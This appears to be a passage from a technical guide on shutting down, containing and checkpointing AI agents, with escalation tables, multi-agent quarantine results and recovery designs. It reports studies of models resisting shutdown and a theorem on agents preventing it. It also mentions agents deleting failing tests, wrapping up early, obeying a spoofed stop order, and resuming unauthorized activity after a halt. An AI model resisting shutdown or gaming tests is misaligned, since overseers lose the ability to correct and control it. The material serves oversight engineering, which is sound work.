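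Messages that the agent refuses should not be lost. The supervisor can queue them outside the agent or return an error to the sender. In OpenAI's service, a message waits up to five minutes for a machine and then fails, and a machine that connects later does not receive it. If moving the upgrade to another server takes seven minutes, the colleague has to send the request again, but should do so only after the first copy has failed. Otherwise the agent might do the work twice.

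### Whether to tell the model

The harness can complete most of the sequence without notifying the model, but notice is still useful. A model told about a reboot ten minutes ahead can avoid starting a large refactoring and can write down its findings while the details are still in its context. If it continues after the reboot, it is less likely to mistake the canceled test suite for a failure of its own code.

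Knowing that it must soon stop can also make an agent's work worse. The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up early near its context limit, which Anthropic calls context anxiety. Replacing earlier conversation with a summary did not help enough, because the same agent continued and the habit could persist. Starting a new agent with a structured handover did help, but it made runs slower and more expensive. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this habit, so one agent could work through a whole project.

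A model may not react to an order to stop in the same way as it reacts to a context limit. But a countdown in the conversation could plausibly have a similar effect, as with the models that stopped reasoning when a message told them to hurry. An agent that expects to end soon might mark a half-tested file as finished or push its changes before the tests are done. Anthropic's engineers removed parts of their harness one at a time to find out which still mattered, and a team could test shutdown notices the same way with each new model.

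The other argument against giving notice is that the model might use the time to prevent the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem about this that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved. The theorem concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent others from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably choose to prevent the shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without the shutdown to what it expects with it. An agent that cares about finishing the upgrade seems to fit this description.

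The most questionable assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad compares the situation to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when asked. An agent's preference for finishing a task can likewise depend on nobody having asked it to stop. Whether a given model has such preferences depends on its training and can't be determined from the theorem.

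For a routine shutdown, the best compromise seems to be to give the model late notice. The harness first saves the state and closes the effect gate. It then tells the model who ordered the stop, why, and whether someone will continue the work, and asks for a handover note with all tools switched off. The model can no longer take hurried last actions, and a bad note does limited harm. If ten minutes remain before a planned reboot, it may be worth the risk to send an earlier, calmer message, such as one asking the agent to start no task longer than five minutes.

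### What models do when told to stop

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Thorstad does not dispute this but argues that it supports only modest conclusions. The most comprehensive study used a single task, and continuing that task caused no significant harm. xAI's Grok 4, one of thirteen models in the study, accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply. The models also stopped when told the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

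Thorstad mainly asks whether such tests show that it would be difficult to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a global catastrophe. The evidence is more directly useful to a team that runs coding agents, whose question is narrower. It suggests that unclear requests are a common cause of noncompliance, and that making a clear request and giving a reason takes almost no effort. It doesn't show that every future model will comply, and the models tested were at least a year old by late 2026.

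The leading developers now say publicly how their models should respond. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behavior it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to correct it or shut it down. Claude may disagree openly, as a conscientious objector, but if an appropriate person or organization wants to stop an action or pause the model entirely, it should not resist through lies, sabotage or escape. Anthropic wants Claude to value not undermining oversight for its own sake, whether or not it accepts the reasons given. A model with that value would not meet Thornley's assumption of indifference.

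Anthropic's constitution also says that Claude should raise objections before starting a task, as a surgeon should decline an operation beforehand rather than walk out halfway, because an unfinished action can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. An agent asked to stop during a database migration should therefore point out that the database is half converted. The overseer can then allow two more minutes or insist that it stop at once.

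OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its GPT models, on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should use good judgment while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the old and new versions, describes a new section on this. Under that section, GPT should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, keep its actions understandable, and report any disagreement or evidence that oversight has failed. Another addition says that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating, so an agent ordered to stop should not pass its remaining work to a subagent.

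OpenAI asks an agent to help actively as well as not resist, and a handover needs that help. Anthropic addresses something similar in a separate rule against secretly holding back effort on an assigned task, which would include writing the handover note.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and training may fall short of it, as Anthropic acknowledges about Claude. Anthropic's constitution makes cooperation depend on who gives the order, since people who have stolen a model or bypassed the company's official processes are not legitimate overseers. Web pages and tool results can also contain fake instructions. A stop request should therefore reach the model through a system message and name the person or program behind it. A careful model might well ignore a request that appears in the middle of a test log.

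### A stop that does not need the agent's help

An agent that cooperates leaves its work in a better state, but the supervisor must be able to stop it without its cooperation. The supervisor should start a timer when it sends the request, and keep the timer where the agent can't change it. The agent can ask for more time, and the supervisor or a person can grant it, but silence or a promising progress report should not extend the limit.

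OpenAI applies this principle on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI designed it to survive failures elsewhere in the infrastructure, and if Control Room itself fails, the models' output also halts. In a small system, the effect gate can likewise refuse all requests when it loses contact with the supervisor, but a supervisor crash then interrupts healthy agents too.

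Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this requirement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that upgrades a software library would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could. Killing the screening agent's process would halt it, but might leave some applicants rejected by an unfinished review.

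## Forcing a stop and confirming that everything has ended

When an agent misses the deadline for a cooperative shutdown, the supervisor must stop it by force. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent "cannot alter, disable, or circumvent". A message to the model does not meet that standard. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested server signals that tell agents automated access is unwelcome, and found that compliance depended strongly on the model. For a running agent, the paper recommends killing the process and revoking its credentials.

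Agents can also obey the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed their display name to match the owner's. Stop orders should therefore go to the supervisor, which can check who sent them, rather than to the agent's chat.

### The escalation sequence

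agnt's *Graceful Shutdown*, the documentation of a tool that manages processes for coding agents, covers the signals in the middle of a forced stop. The sequence below combines them with container, credential and epoch controls from other sources.

| Step | What it newly reaches | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the agent to shut down | A harness that works and cooperates | A harness that has hung or ignores the request |
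| 2. Send SIGTERM to the whole process group | Child processes such as the test suite, without the harness's help | Programs that catch the signal and carry on |
| 3. Wait a few seconds, then send SIGKILL to the group | Programs that did not exit | Processes that have left the group |
| 4. Kill the control group and remove the container | Processes in other groups, and rules that would restart the container | Anything on another machine |
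| 5. Withdraw the credentials | Remote jobs that still have to log in | Work that a service has already accepted, and other credentials derived from the old ones |
| 6. Have outside services refuse the old epoch number | Late requests that still carry valid credentials | Services that do not check the number, and effects that have already happened |

SIGTERM is a request to exit, and a program can save its files before exiting or ignore the request. agnt normally sends SIGTERM to all its processes, waits up to five seconds and sends SIGKILL to any that remain. If the caller allows less than three seconds, as when a user presses Ctrl+C, agnt sends SIGKILL immediately. This usually takes under half a second but can leave partly written output files. Once a shutdown has begun, agnt doesn't register new processes, so an agent can't use it to start another test run while the old one is being stopped.

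A program can leave its process group by starting one of its own. A Linux control group, which the supervisor may already use to freeze the agent, is harder to leave. According to the Linux kernel documentation, writing 1 to the group's `cgroup.kill` file sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in all groups below it, including any that start during the kill. The group's `populated` entry changes to 0 when no live process remains. The supervisor should wait for this change, because a process stuck in a disk operation may not die right away.

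Another program may restart what the supervisor has just killed. Kubernetes by default restarts a container whose program has exited, and Symphony's retries would restart the agent. The supervisor has to delete the rule that keeps the container running and cancel its own retries. It should copy the workspace and any local logs first, since removing a container usually deletes its files.

The last two steps deal with work that has left the machine. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested what happens to an effect that an agent scheduled before the stop. They cancelled the task, waited for confirmation and then let the effect arrive. With cancellation alone, the effect went through in both runs. In another run, they also retired the epoch number in the ledger that issues permissions, which prevented new permissions but did not stop the scheduled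 effect. When the receiving service also refused the old number, it rejected the effect in both runs and continued to do so after a restart.

The test used a real child process but a simulated local service, so it shows which control stops a late effect, but not how commercial services behave. Khan found similar late effects in real agent frameworks. An effect gate can block them for services that don't check epoch numbers.

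### When to withdraw access first

In this sequence, the agent keeps its access until almost the end. Suppose the supervisor asks the upgrade agent to stop at 2:40:00, allows 30 seconds, then sends SIGTERM and waits another five seconds. The agent can still push code and order machines until 2:40:35. That access is acceptable if the agent is merely slow, and useful if it needs to push unfinished work to the repository.

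If the agent is deleting data or placing orders that nobody wants, 35 seconds is too long to wait. The supervisor should close the effect gate and withdraw the credentials at 2:40:00, before it sends any request or signal. It should do the same if it has lost contact with the agent's machine, because outside services can still refuse the agent's requests even when no signal can reach it.

Revoking credentials early may cut off a tool between two related changes and leave the agent unable to save anything except to its local disk. It also cuts off other agents that share the credential. Reopening a gate is easier than replacing a revoked credential, so it makes sense to close the gate at the first suspicion and revoke the credentials once the decision to stop is final. If the agent can get around the gate, however, the supervisor needs to revoke the credentials immediately.

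### Children that outlive their parent

Killing a process does not kill the processes it started. The operating system gives them a new parent, and they keep running. In an example from agnt, one command starts a web server, plus a bundler and a type checker that both watch the source files for changes. If the supervisor killed only the parent, these three processes could keep writing files while the next agent was editing them.

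ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation*, an August 2026 post from the developers of an agent framework, describes a test in which an operator approved the shell command `sleep 120`, which waits for two minutes, and then pressed Stop. The chat window showed the command as interrupted, with exit code 1. But when the developers checked the machine, the shell and its `sleep 120` child process were still running.

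The framework had run the tool on a separate thread, and Python has no safe way to kill a thread. When the operator pressed Stop, the framework revoked the thread's permission to report results and kept its late output out of the conversation. But the shell tool could not detect the revocation, so it kept waiting for its command to finish.

ConnectOnion has since changed the tool for hosted runs. It now starts each command in a new session, which has its own process group, and checks repeatedly whether it still has permission. If not, it sends SIGTERM to the group, then SIGKILL if any process is still running after a short grace period. Commands that a developer runs locally still work the old way.

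The accompanying test starts a real child process, records its process ID, sends the same interrupt an operator would, and passes only if that process no longer exists. ConnectOnion recommends this approach for every tool that starts something outside the agent, such as a browser job or a session with a provider. A test that looked for the word "interrupted" in the run's record would have passed while the command was still running.

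Because the repair gives each command its own process group, a supervisor that sent SIGKILL to the harness's group would kill the harness but leave the command running. The harness could then no longer clean up. If both were in one control group, the supervisor could kill them together.

A leftover child process can also keep its parent alive. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes tests in which 16 agents ran scientific simulations. If an agent called the text tool awk without naming a file, awk waited forever for typed input. In one run, two agents stayed alive for 941 and 1,461 seconds after replying because such a command was still waiting. A supervisor that treated the reply as the end of the run would have missed that these agents were still running.

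### Stopping one agent among several

When agents work together, stopping the one that made a mistake may come too late, because others may already have read its output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the controls that existing systems give an operator. One of these systems is A2A, a protocol agents use to delegate tasks to each other.

| System | What an operator can stop | Work already under way |
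|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | The agent attempts to cancel it, without a guarantee |
| LangGraph | One run or several | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| CrewAI | Nothing directly, though runs have time and iteration limits | Human review comes only after the tool has run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, at once or after the current turn | Asynchronous tools stop when they next wait, and others continue |

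None of the four can find the agents that have used a faulty output.

A test in a smart-home service with three agents demonstrates the problem. A planner supplies a device schedule once, at startup. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and switches a desk lamp. An automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule. The schedule contained a wrong entry. Once the assistant had read it, the error stayed in its conversation memory and affected every later answer.

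An alert identified the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then the assistant had typically sent seven wrong lamp commands. Another 13 remained, with the first due 7.6 seconds after the alert. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs.

| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands | Wrong answers | Automation commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
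| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut off the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AIRLOCK, selective cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule did not help, because the assistant had already read it. AIRLOCK's full quarantine did no better here than stopping the team, and no response produced a correct answer, since none of them repaired the assistant's memory. When the alert came before the assistant's first read, the simplest response, blocking the schedule, worked best and kept all 45 answers correct. AIRLOCK averaged nine correct answers, because its block arrived before the read in only one of five runs.

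AIRLOCK sends every message, file read and device command through a program on each host, which records what each agent has read. After an alert, it follows these records from the faulty output to everything that used it. Full quarantine pauses the affected agents and blocks their actions. The selective cut aims to interrupt less healthy work by using a set of switches, such as pausing one task or revoking one permission. It chooses the set C that minimizes Σ c(a) over all switches a in C, where c(a) estimates the healthy work that switch a would interrupt. The chosen set must leave no path from the faulty output to a protected action.

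Switches also have to work in time. AIRLOCK allows 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for the switch to take effect, and it counts a switch only if both steps would finish before the earliest moment the action could happen. A lamp command due in 7.6 seconds leaves plenty of time. If the margin is too small, AIRLOCK also applies a wider temporary hold, which it lifts only after every host involved has confirmed the switches. In the smart home, the selective cut revoked the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant could still answer questions, although its answers were wrong.

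The trade-off between stopping only the source of an error and stopping everything is clearer in tests with seven agents on three sites. Scripted workers replaced language models, and a prepared alert always identified the true source of the error. Under A2A, cancelling only the faulty agent prevented every later wrong effect in 12 of 42 runs and preserved a median of 94 percent of the healthy work that was at risk. Cancelling everything prevented all later wrong effects in all 42 runs but preserved none of that work.

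LangGraph's return to an earlier checkpoint succeeded in all 18 runs, but only 16 percent of the healthy work survived without being repeated, and the repeated work included 25 actions on outside systems. AIRLOCK succeeded in all 42 runs. It kept a median of 83 percent of the healthy work with full quarantine and 100 percent with the selective cut, though matched runs showed no reliable difference between the two. The difference was clear in ten runs where faulty agents kept launching new tasks as fast as the test allowed. Quarantine kept 54 percent of the healthy work in those runs, and the selective cut kept all of it.

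Zhan and colleagues also tested language models from several companies in rooms with physical lamps. In the runs that AIRLOCK controlled, no wrong lamp command or announcement got through after the alert. A larger test with 63 agents went badly. The central program fell up to a minute and a half behind in reading the hosts' records. In 22 runs it never confirmed containment, though it did not declare success in those runs either. Only one run had no wrong effects after the alert. For now, the design seems suited to about ten agents.

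All these results assume that agents may malfunction or act on bad data but do not attack the runtime's controls or find ways around them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, halting the running experiments did not end unauthorized activity by agents at OpenAI, because newly started agents resumed it.

### A checklist for a completed stop

A supervisor may be wrong to declare a stop complete even when the cancellation is confirmed, the token is revoked and the process is dead. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider before the stop. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect. The checklist below therefore includes systems beyond the agent's own machine.

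| Check | Evidence that it has ended | Example from the overnight upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | `populated` is 0 for every control group the run used, on every machine | The harness, the test suite and any database server the tests started |
| Scheduled jobs | No timer, retry rule or web trigger can start the work again | A nightly rerun of the tests |
| Remote tasks | The provider reports a final state, beyond accepting the cancellation | The order for the test machine |
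| Queued messages | Every message has a recorded outcome | A request to a second agent to review the changes |
| Credentials | Their issuers reject them and everything derived from them | The access token for the repository |
| Stored instructions | No new agent can load suspect notes, plans or rules | The progress file and the handover note |

A confirmed cancellation is weak evidence that a remote task has stopped. Under the Model Context Protocol's specification, which Zhan and colleagues quote, the receiver may ignore a cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The supervisor has to ask for the task's final state and any effects it had before it ended.

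Empty queues can also be misleading, because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is in transit between them, as in Chandy and Lamport's example of the lost token. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent with exactly one outcome: the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire. If the receiver accepted it, the supervisor must also check the work that followed.

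Revoking credentials ends an agent's access but may leave its account in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent's registration and trust relationships can remain after revocation as a dormant threat. If the agent will not return, the operator should delete its identity, remove it from all access lists, and transfer or shut down whatever it owns.

Agents that the stopped agent delegated work to need more care. *VERA* (2026) shows that revoking everything below an agent in the delegation tree can cut off a shared agent that someone else has also authorized. Revocation can also miss agents in another organization's systems. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a shared agent may continue only after it switches to a current permission that does not depend on the stopped run. Otherwise, it would keep acting under the old permission.

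Stored instructions are easy to forget because they do nothing until another agent reads them. Suppose the supervisor stopped the upgrade because the agent had begun deleting failing tests. If the progress file recommends this method, the next agent may do the same. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists other places to check, including memories, summaries, search indexes, skills, cached plans and shared files. It recommends isolating suspect material and recording where it came from before deleting anything, because deletion could destroy evidence needed to reconstruct the incident.

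These checks should have three possible results. Zhu and Wang call a stop "quiescent" when the evidence is complete, "not quiescent" when something is known to be live, and "indeterminate" when evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes either of the other two results to "quiescent". If the rental company has not answered by 2:45, the stop remains indeterminate, even if every local process is dead. If the company then confirms that it delivered the machine before the stop, the order is settled, but somebody still has to return the machine to end the charges.

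## Saving state so that a run can be recovered

After a crash or a forced stop, a run can continue only from state that the harness or the supervisor saved beforehand. No checkpoint covers everything. A checkpoint's recovery boundary is the line between what a restore brings back and what it leaves unchanged. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues sorted twelve systems by this boundary. Some restore the agent framework's own records, some the files in the workspace, and some the whole machine.

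### Framework records, workspace files and whole machines

LangGraph and CrewAI save framework state, which includes the conversation, the results of finished steps and the steps still to run, but they don't save project files or running programs.

LangGraph can save a snapshot after each round of steps, and each step's output as soon as that step finishes. According to LangChain, a setting determines how much a crash destroys. In "exit" mode, LangGraph writes only when the run ends, so a crash mid-run would erase the record of the whole run. In "async" mode, it writes while the next step is running, which leaves a small risk of losing the latest snapshot. In "sync" mode, it finishes writing before the next step starts, which slows the run somewhat. None of these modes helps much if a developer puts the entire job into one ordinary function, because LangGraph saves only between steps.

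CrewAI saves a checkpoint whenever an agent finishes a task, unless the developer chooses a more frequent event, such as every completed model call. If an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the failure and the run continues. A restore leaves out some of the developer's own code. For example, CrewAI can't save a function that rejects any result in which the agent has deleted tests, so that check doesn't run after a restore. CrewAI warns about this when it writes the checkpoint, which may be hours before anyone restores it.

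The coding agents Cline and Claude Code save workspace files. Cline's *Checkpoints* says that Cline commits all project files to a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own, after every tool use, including shell commands. The user can then restore the files, the conversation or both.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes a checkpoint before each user prompt and tracks only the edits that Claude makes with its file-editing tools. If Claude runs a shell command that renames a function in 200 files, rewinding to a checkpoint does not undo the change. Rewinding also leaves most edits by subagents in place. If an overnight run consists of a single prompt, its only checkpoint is from before the work began. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

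E2B saves the whole machine, but only when a developer's program requests a snapshot. It briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its files and memory, and then resumes it. To restore the saved state, the program starts one or more new sandboxes from the snapshot. The program can also request a snapshot of the files alone, which is smaller and faster to take but requires a reboot to restore, according to E2B's *filesystem only snapshots*.

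The table shows how these boundaries apply if the overnight upgrade crashes at 2:40. For E2B, it shows the best case, in which a full snapshot was taken just before the crash.

| Part of the upgrade | LangGraph, CrewAI | Cline, Claude Code | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Returns to the last saved step | Kept with the session | Restored if the harness runs inside the sandbox |
| Edited files | Remain as they are, if the disk survives | Restored, but in Claude Code only tracked edits | Restored |
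| Software installed outside the project | Outside the boundary | Outside the boundary | Restored |
| Running test suite | Lost | Lost | Continues in the middle of a test |
| Connection waiting for the order's confirmation | Lost | Lost | Broken |
| Order for the test machine | Remains in force | Remains in force | Remains in force |

A team can combine several ways of saving state, for example by using LangGraph to save the conversation and E2B to save the machine. The saved conversation and machine then have to match when the agent resumes.

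### How Anthropic moved the log out of the container

Anthropic's hosted agents originally kept the session log, the harness and the sandbox in one container, so the agent could edit files directly and the engineers did not have to design connections between services. But if the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers had to get it working again without being able to tell which part was at fault.

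The harness also relied on everything Claude worked on being in the same container. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

Anthropic therefore separated the three parts so that each could fail or be replaced independently. The harness now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, using `execute(name, input)`, which returns text. If the container fails, the harness receives an error and passes it to Claude. If Claude decides to retry, `provision({resources})` can set up a new container from a standard recipe.

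During the run, the harness records events in the session log with `emitEvent(id, event)`. If the harness crashes, a new one starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event, without needing anything from the old harness's memory.

If the harness crashed during the upgrade at 2:40, its replacement would find two calls without results in the log, and the test suite might still be running in the sandbox. If the container crashed instead, the log would be complete but the edited files would be lost. Anthropic's setup clones the repository into each new container, so the agent would restart from the last version it had pushed and have to repeat any later edits. Pushing each converted file to a separate branch would avoid most of that work.

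The change also made sessions start faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container, even if it never used one. Now the harness requests a container only when Claude needs it. The time to first token, the wait between accepting work and producing the first piece of a response, fell by roughly 60 percent at the median and by over 90 percent at the 95th percentile. Anthropic gives no figures for how often sessions recover from a crash.

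### What survives hibernation on Cloudflare

Cloudflare's platform removes an idle agent from memory and wakes it for a request, an email or a scheduled task. The agent uses no computing time while it hibernates. If 10,000 agents are each active 1 percent of the time, only about 100 run at any moment.

An agent that hibernates, like one that restarts, keeps only what it saved to its database, including its scheduled tasks and the data it stored for each connected client. An agent that can hibernate safely therefore already has much of what it needs to recover from a crash.

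Cloudflare offers fibers for work that a crash might cut short. A fiber is a function whose progress the platform records in the database. The developer calls `stash()` at chosen points to save intermediate results. If the agent stops partway through a fiber, the platform passes the latest saved results to a recovery function the next time the agent wakes. Cloudflare doesn't repeat the work automatically, so the developer has to write the code for what should happen after each saved point.

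An agent should not stay awake while it waits for a long outside job. Cloudflare's example agent gives the outside service an address to call when the job is done, saves the job's identifier and hibernates. In the upgrade, the rental company's confirmation would then arrive as a new request that wakes the agent, so there would be no open connection to lose. If the company doesn't support such calls, the agent could wake on a schedule and check whether the job is done. Cloudflare considers a structured plan in the database the most robust way to remind the model what it was doing, because the plan shows which step has just ended and which comes next.

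Hibernation or a crash can also cut off a model's reply. With OpenAI's models, the agent can save the reply's identifier and fetch the completed text later without using extra tokens. With Anthropic's models, the agent saves the partial text and sends a message asking the model to continue.

### Saving the machine only when something has changed

If the whole machine were saved after every step, a crash would lose very little work, but saving that often can overload a server that runs many agents. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings from a server with 128 processor cores. A snapshot of the files took at most 22 milliseconds, while saving the memory of 64 processes at once, with one gigabyte each, took 47 seconds.

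Most steps don't need a checkpoint, because the agent only reads a file or prints something, but it's hard to tell which steps do from the command alone. For example, `python script.py` might edit files, start a server or only print a result. The operating system can detect the changes but not where an agent's step begins and ends. Crab combines information from the agent and the operating system.

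1. A proxy between the agent and the model detects the agent's next request to the model. The tool calls of the previous step have then finished, so this is a safe point.
2. A monitor in the Linux kernel reports which files, processes and memory have changed since the last checkpoint. It ignores short-lived processes that have already ended.
3. Crab saves nothing, only the files, only the processes, or both.
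4. It saves them while the model is writing its reply. If the reply arrives first, the proxy holds it back until the checkpoint is complete.

The next step therefore can't begin until the state it depends on is safe. Crab also makes a checkpoint available only when all its parts are complete, so a crash during a save can't produce a half-finished recovery point.

If the agent's own program runs inside the sandbox, Crab doesn't save the program's memory, because it changes at nearly every step and would have to be saved each time. After a restore, the program may therefore be a few steps behind the files and repeat old requests to the model. The proxy answers these from its stored history, without carrying out the old actions again, until the program catches up.

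For each benchmark, Wu and colleagues chose 100 tasks that the agent could solve without a crash. They recorded each run, replayed it with one crash at a random point, and checked whether it still met the benchmark's success criterion.

| Agent and benchmark | Restoring the conversation only | Restoring conversation and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
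| iFlow CLI, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

SWE-bench tasks are bug fixes in real software projects and are scored on the final code change, so restoring the files is usually enough. Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on programs that are still running, which restoring the files does not bring back. The library upgrade is like a SWE-bench task unless its tests need a database server that the agent started hours earlier.

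Runs with Crab, including the crash and recovery, took at most 1.9 percent longer than runs with no crash or checkpoints. Restarting the task took up to 1.67 times as long. Saving files and processes after every step took up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on the server. Crab saved nothing after 70 to 87 percent of steps, depending on the agent. Its monitor missed no changes in 2,063 steps that the researchers labeled by hand.

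The 100 percent result comes from replaying recorded runs, which keeps the model's choices from affecting the test. It shows that Crab restored the sandbox correctly, not that a live model would always finish the task. A smaller trial compared live runs with replays for the simpler methods. Restoring only the conversation worked in 28 percent of live runs and 6 percent of replays, apparently because the live model repaired some of the damage. Restoring the files as well worked in 34 percent of live runs and 48 percent of replays.

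The tests also did not cover effects outside the sandbox. When the agent runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox crashes during a command, Crab restores the sandbox and sends the command again. This is right for a command that runs a test suite, but resending a command that orders a test machine could place a second order.

Other researchers try to make each checkpoint faster. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and processes together in milliseconds by switching between filesystem layers while the sandbox runs.

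### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take up time, and rare ones mean more lost work after a crash. A formula that Young published in 1974 balances the two:

T = √(2 × C × M)

T is the interval between checkpoints, C is the time it takes to save one, and M is the mean time between failures. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains where the formula comes from. Saving takes C/T of the time. A crash comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work. This happens once every M on average, so crashes waste T/(2M) of the time. The sum of the two shares is smallest when they are equal, and solving C/T = T/(2M) for T gives the formula, T = √(2CM).

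If a checkpoint takes 5 seconds and the agent crashes every 10 hours on average, T is √(2 × 5 × 36,000) = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes. Each share is then 0.83 percent, for a total overhead of about 1.7 percent. The interval does not have to be exact, since saving every 5 or 20 minutes would raise the overhead only to 2.1 percent.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applied the formula to a model training run on 504 graphics processors, with a mean time between failures of 56.2 hours. In the last phase, the operators saved the run's state every 81.5 minutes, which was 1.4 times the best interval. The total overhead was 1.82 percent, compared with 1.72 percent at the best interval.

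The formula suits agents less well, partly because a checkpoint may have to wait for a safe point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Checkpointing* describes this limit in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models, which never interrupts a tool call to save. If the upgrade last saved at 2:26 and the next checkpoint came due at 2:36, that checkpoint would have to wait until the test suite ended at 2:43. A crash at 2:42 would then destroy 16 minutes of work. METR, an AI evaluation group, built a system on Inspect with a default checkpoint interval of ten minutes, according to its guide, *Checkpointing & resume*. METR recommends the longest interval that keeps the possible loss acceptable.

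The formula also assumes that redoing work takes as long as the work did the first time. According to *RippleCP* (2026), the time needed to redo work is not known for coding agents, since a small piece of saved state may influence much of what follows. Its method, still at the pilot stage, starts two copies of a run from the same point, one with a checkpoint and one without. It then brings both to the same failure and compares how long they take to recover.

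*Belayer* (2026), a system for training agents, instead decides after each step whether to save, by comparing the expected time to redo lost work with the part of the saving time that would not fit into the wait for the model's next reply. For the upgrade, the simpler rule of saving after each test run might be enough, because the results of each run take eight minutes to produce.

Failures that go unnoticed at first are another problem. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that the formula holds when the system detects errors much faster than it saves checkpoints. If an agent saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, began deleting tests at midnight and wasn't noticed by the supervisor until 2:40, the last 16 checkpoints would all contain the damage. The supervisor therefore has to keep older checkpoints too.

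Most importantly, the formula applies only to work that the agent can safely redo. It measures losses in time, which makes sense for edits and test runs. Repeating the order for the test machine would take only seconds, but the team would pay for two machines. Saving more often reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the agent could still place the order between the last checkpoint and the crash.

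### Recording an effect before carrying it out

The harness therefore needs to log each effect separately, before attempting it. It records what it is about to do, including the arguments and the idempotency key, and sends the request only after the storage confirms the write. It logs the result when the response arrives. After a crash, the log can be in one of three states.

| What the log contains | What the new harness can conclude |
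|---|---|
| No entry for the order | The order never went out, so it is safe to place it |
| The intended order, without a result | The order may or may not have gone out, so the harness has to find out first |
| The intended order and its result | The order went out, so the harness must not repeat it |

If the harness logged the order only after sending it, a missing entry could mean either that it never sent the order or that it crashed before logging it. The new harness would have no reason to check and might order a second machine.

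Cloudflare's example agent has this gap. It starts a 20-minute test pipeline and saves the pipeline's identifier only after the outside service has answered. If the agent crashed in between, the pipeline would run, but its identifier wouldn't be in the database. The agent would eventually learn of the pipeline from the final callback, which names the task, but it might have restarted and started another pipeline by then. Cloudflare's `startFiber` function reduces the risk for incoming jobs by storing each one under an idempotency key, so that a repeated request doesn't start the job twice.

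A framework's checkpoints are no substitute for this log. In LangGraph's "async" mode, the first step can run before any checkpoint exists. LangChain advises developers to record a job in their own database before starting the run if they need to know whether it was lost or never arrived. Frameworks can also repeat work whose results they have saved. Khan found that LangGraph 1.2.9 did this after a forced kill, and that CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed methods, contrary to its documentation.

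The log also has to be stored outside the part of the system that a snapshot restores. If it were a file in the sandbox, restoring a snapshot from 2:30 would also return the log to its 2:30 state, and the entry for an order from 2:38 would be lost. A log on separate storage, as in Anthropic's design, keeps that entry.

### Testing a checkpoint by restoring it elsewhere

Checkpoints can fail without anyone noticing. When Inspect fails to save one, it logs a warning and by default lets the run continue. METR notes that an agent without checkpoint support produces no checkpoints, even with the setting switched on. METR recommends confirming on a short run that checkpoints appear before relying on them in a run of several days.

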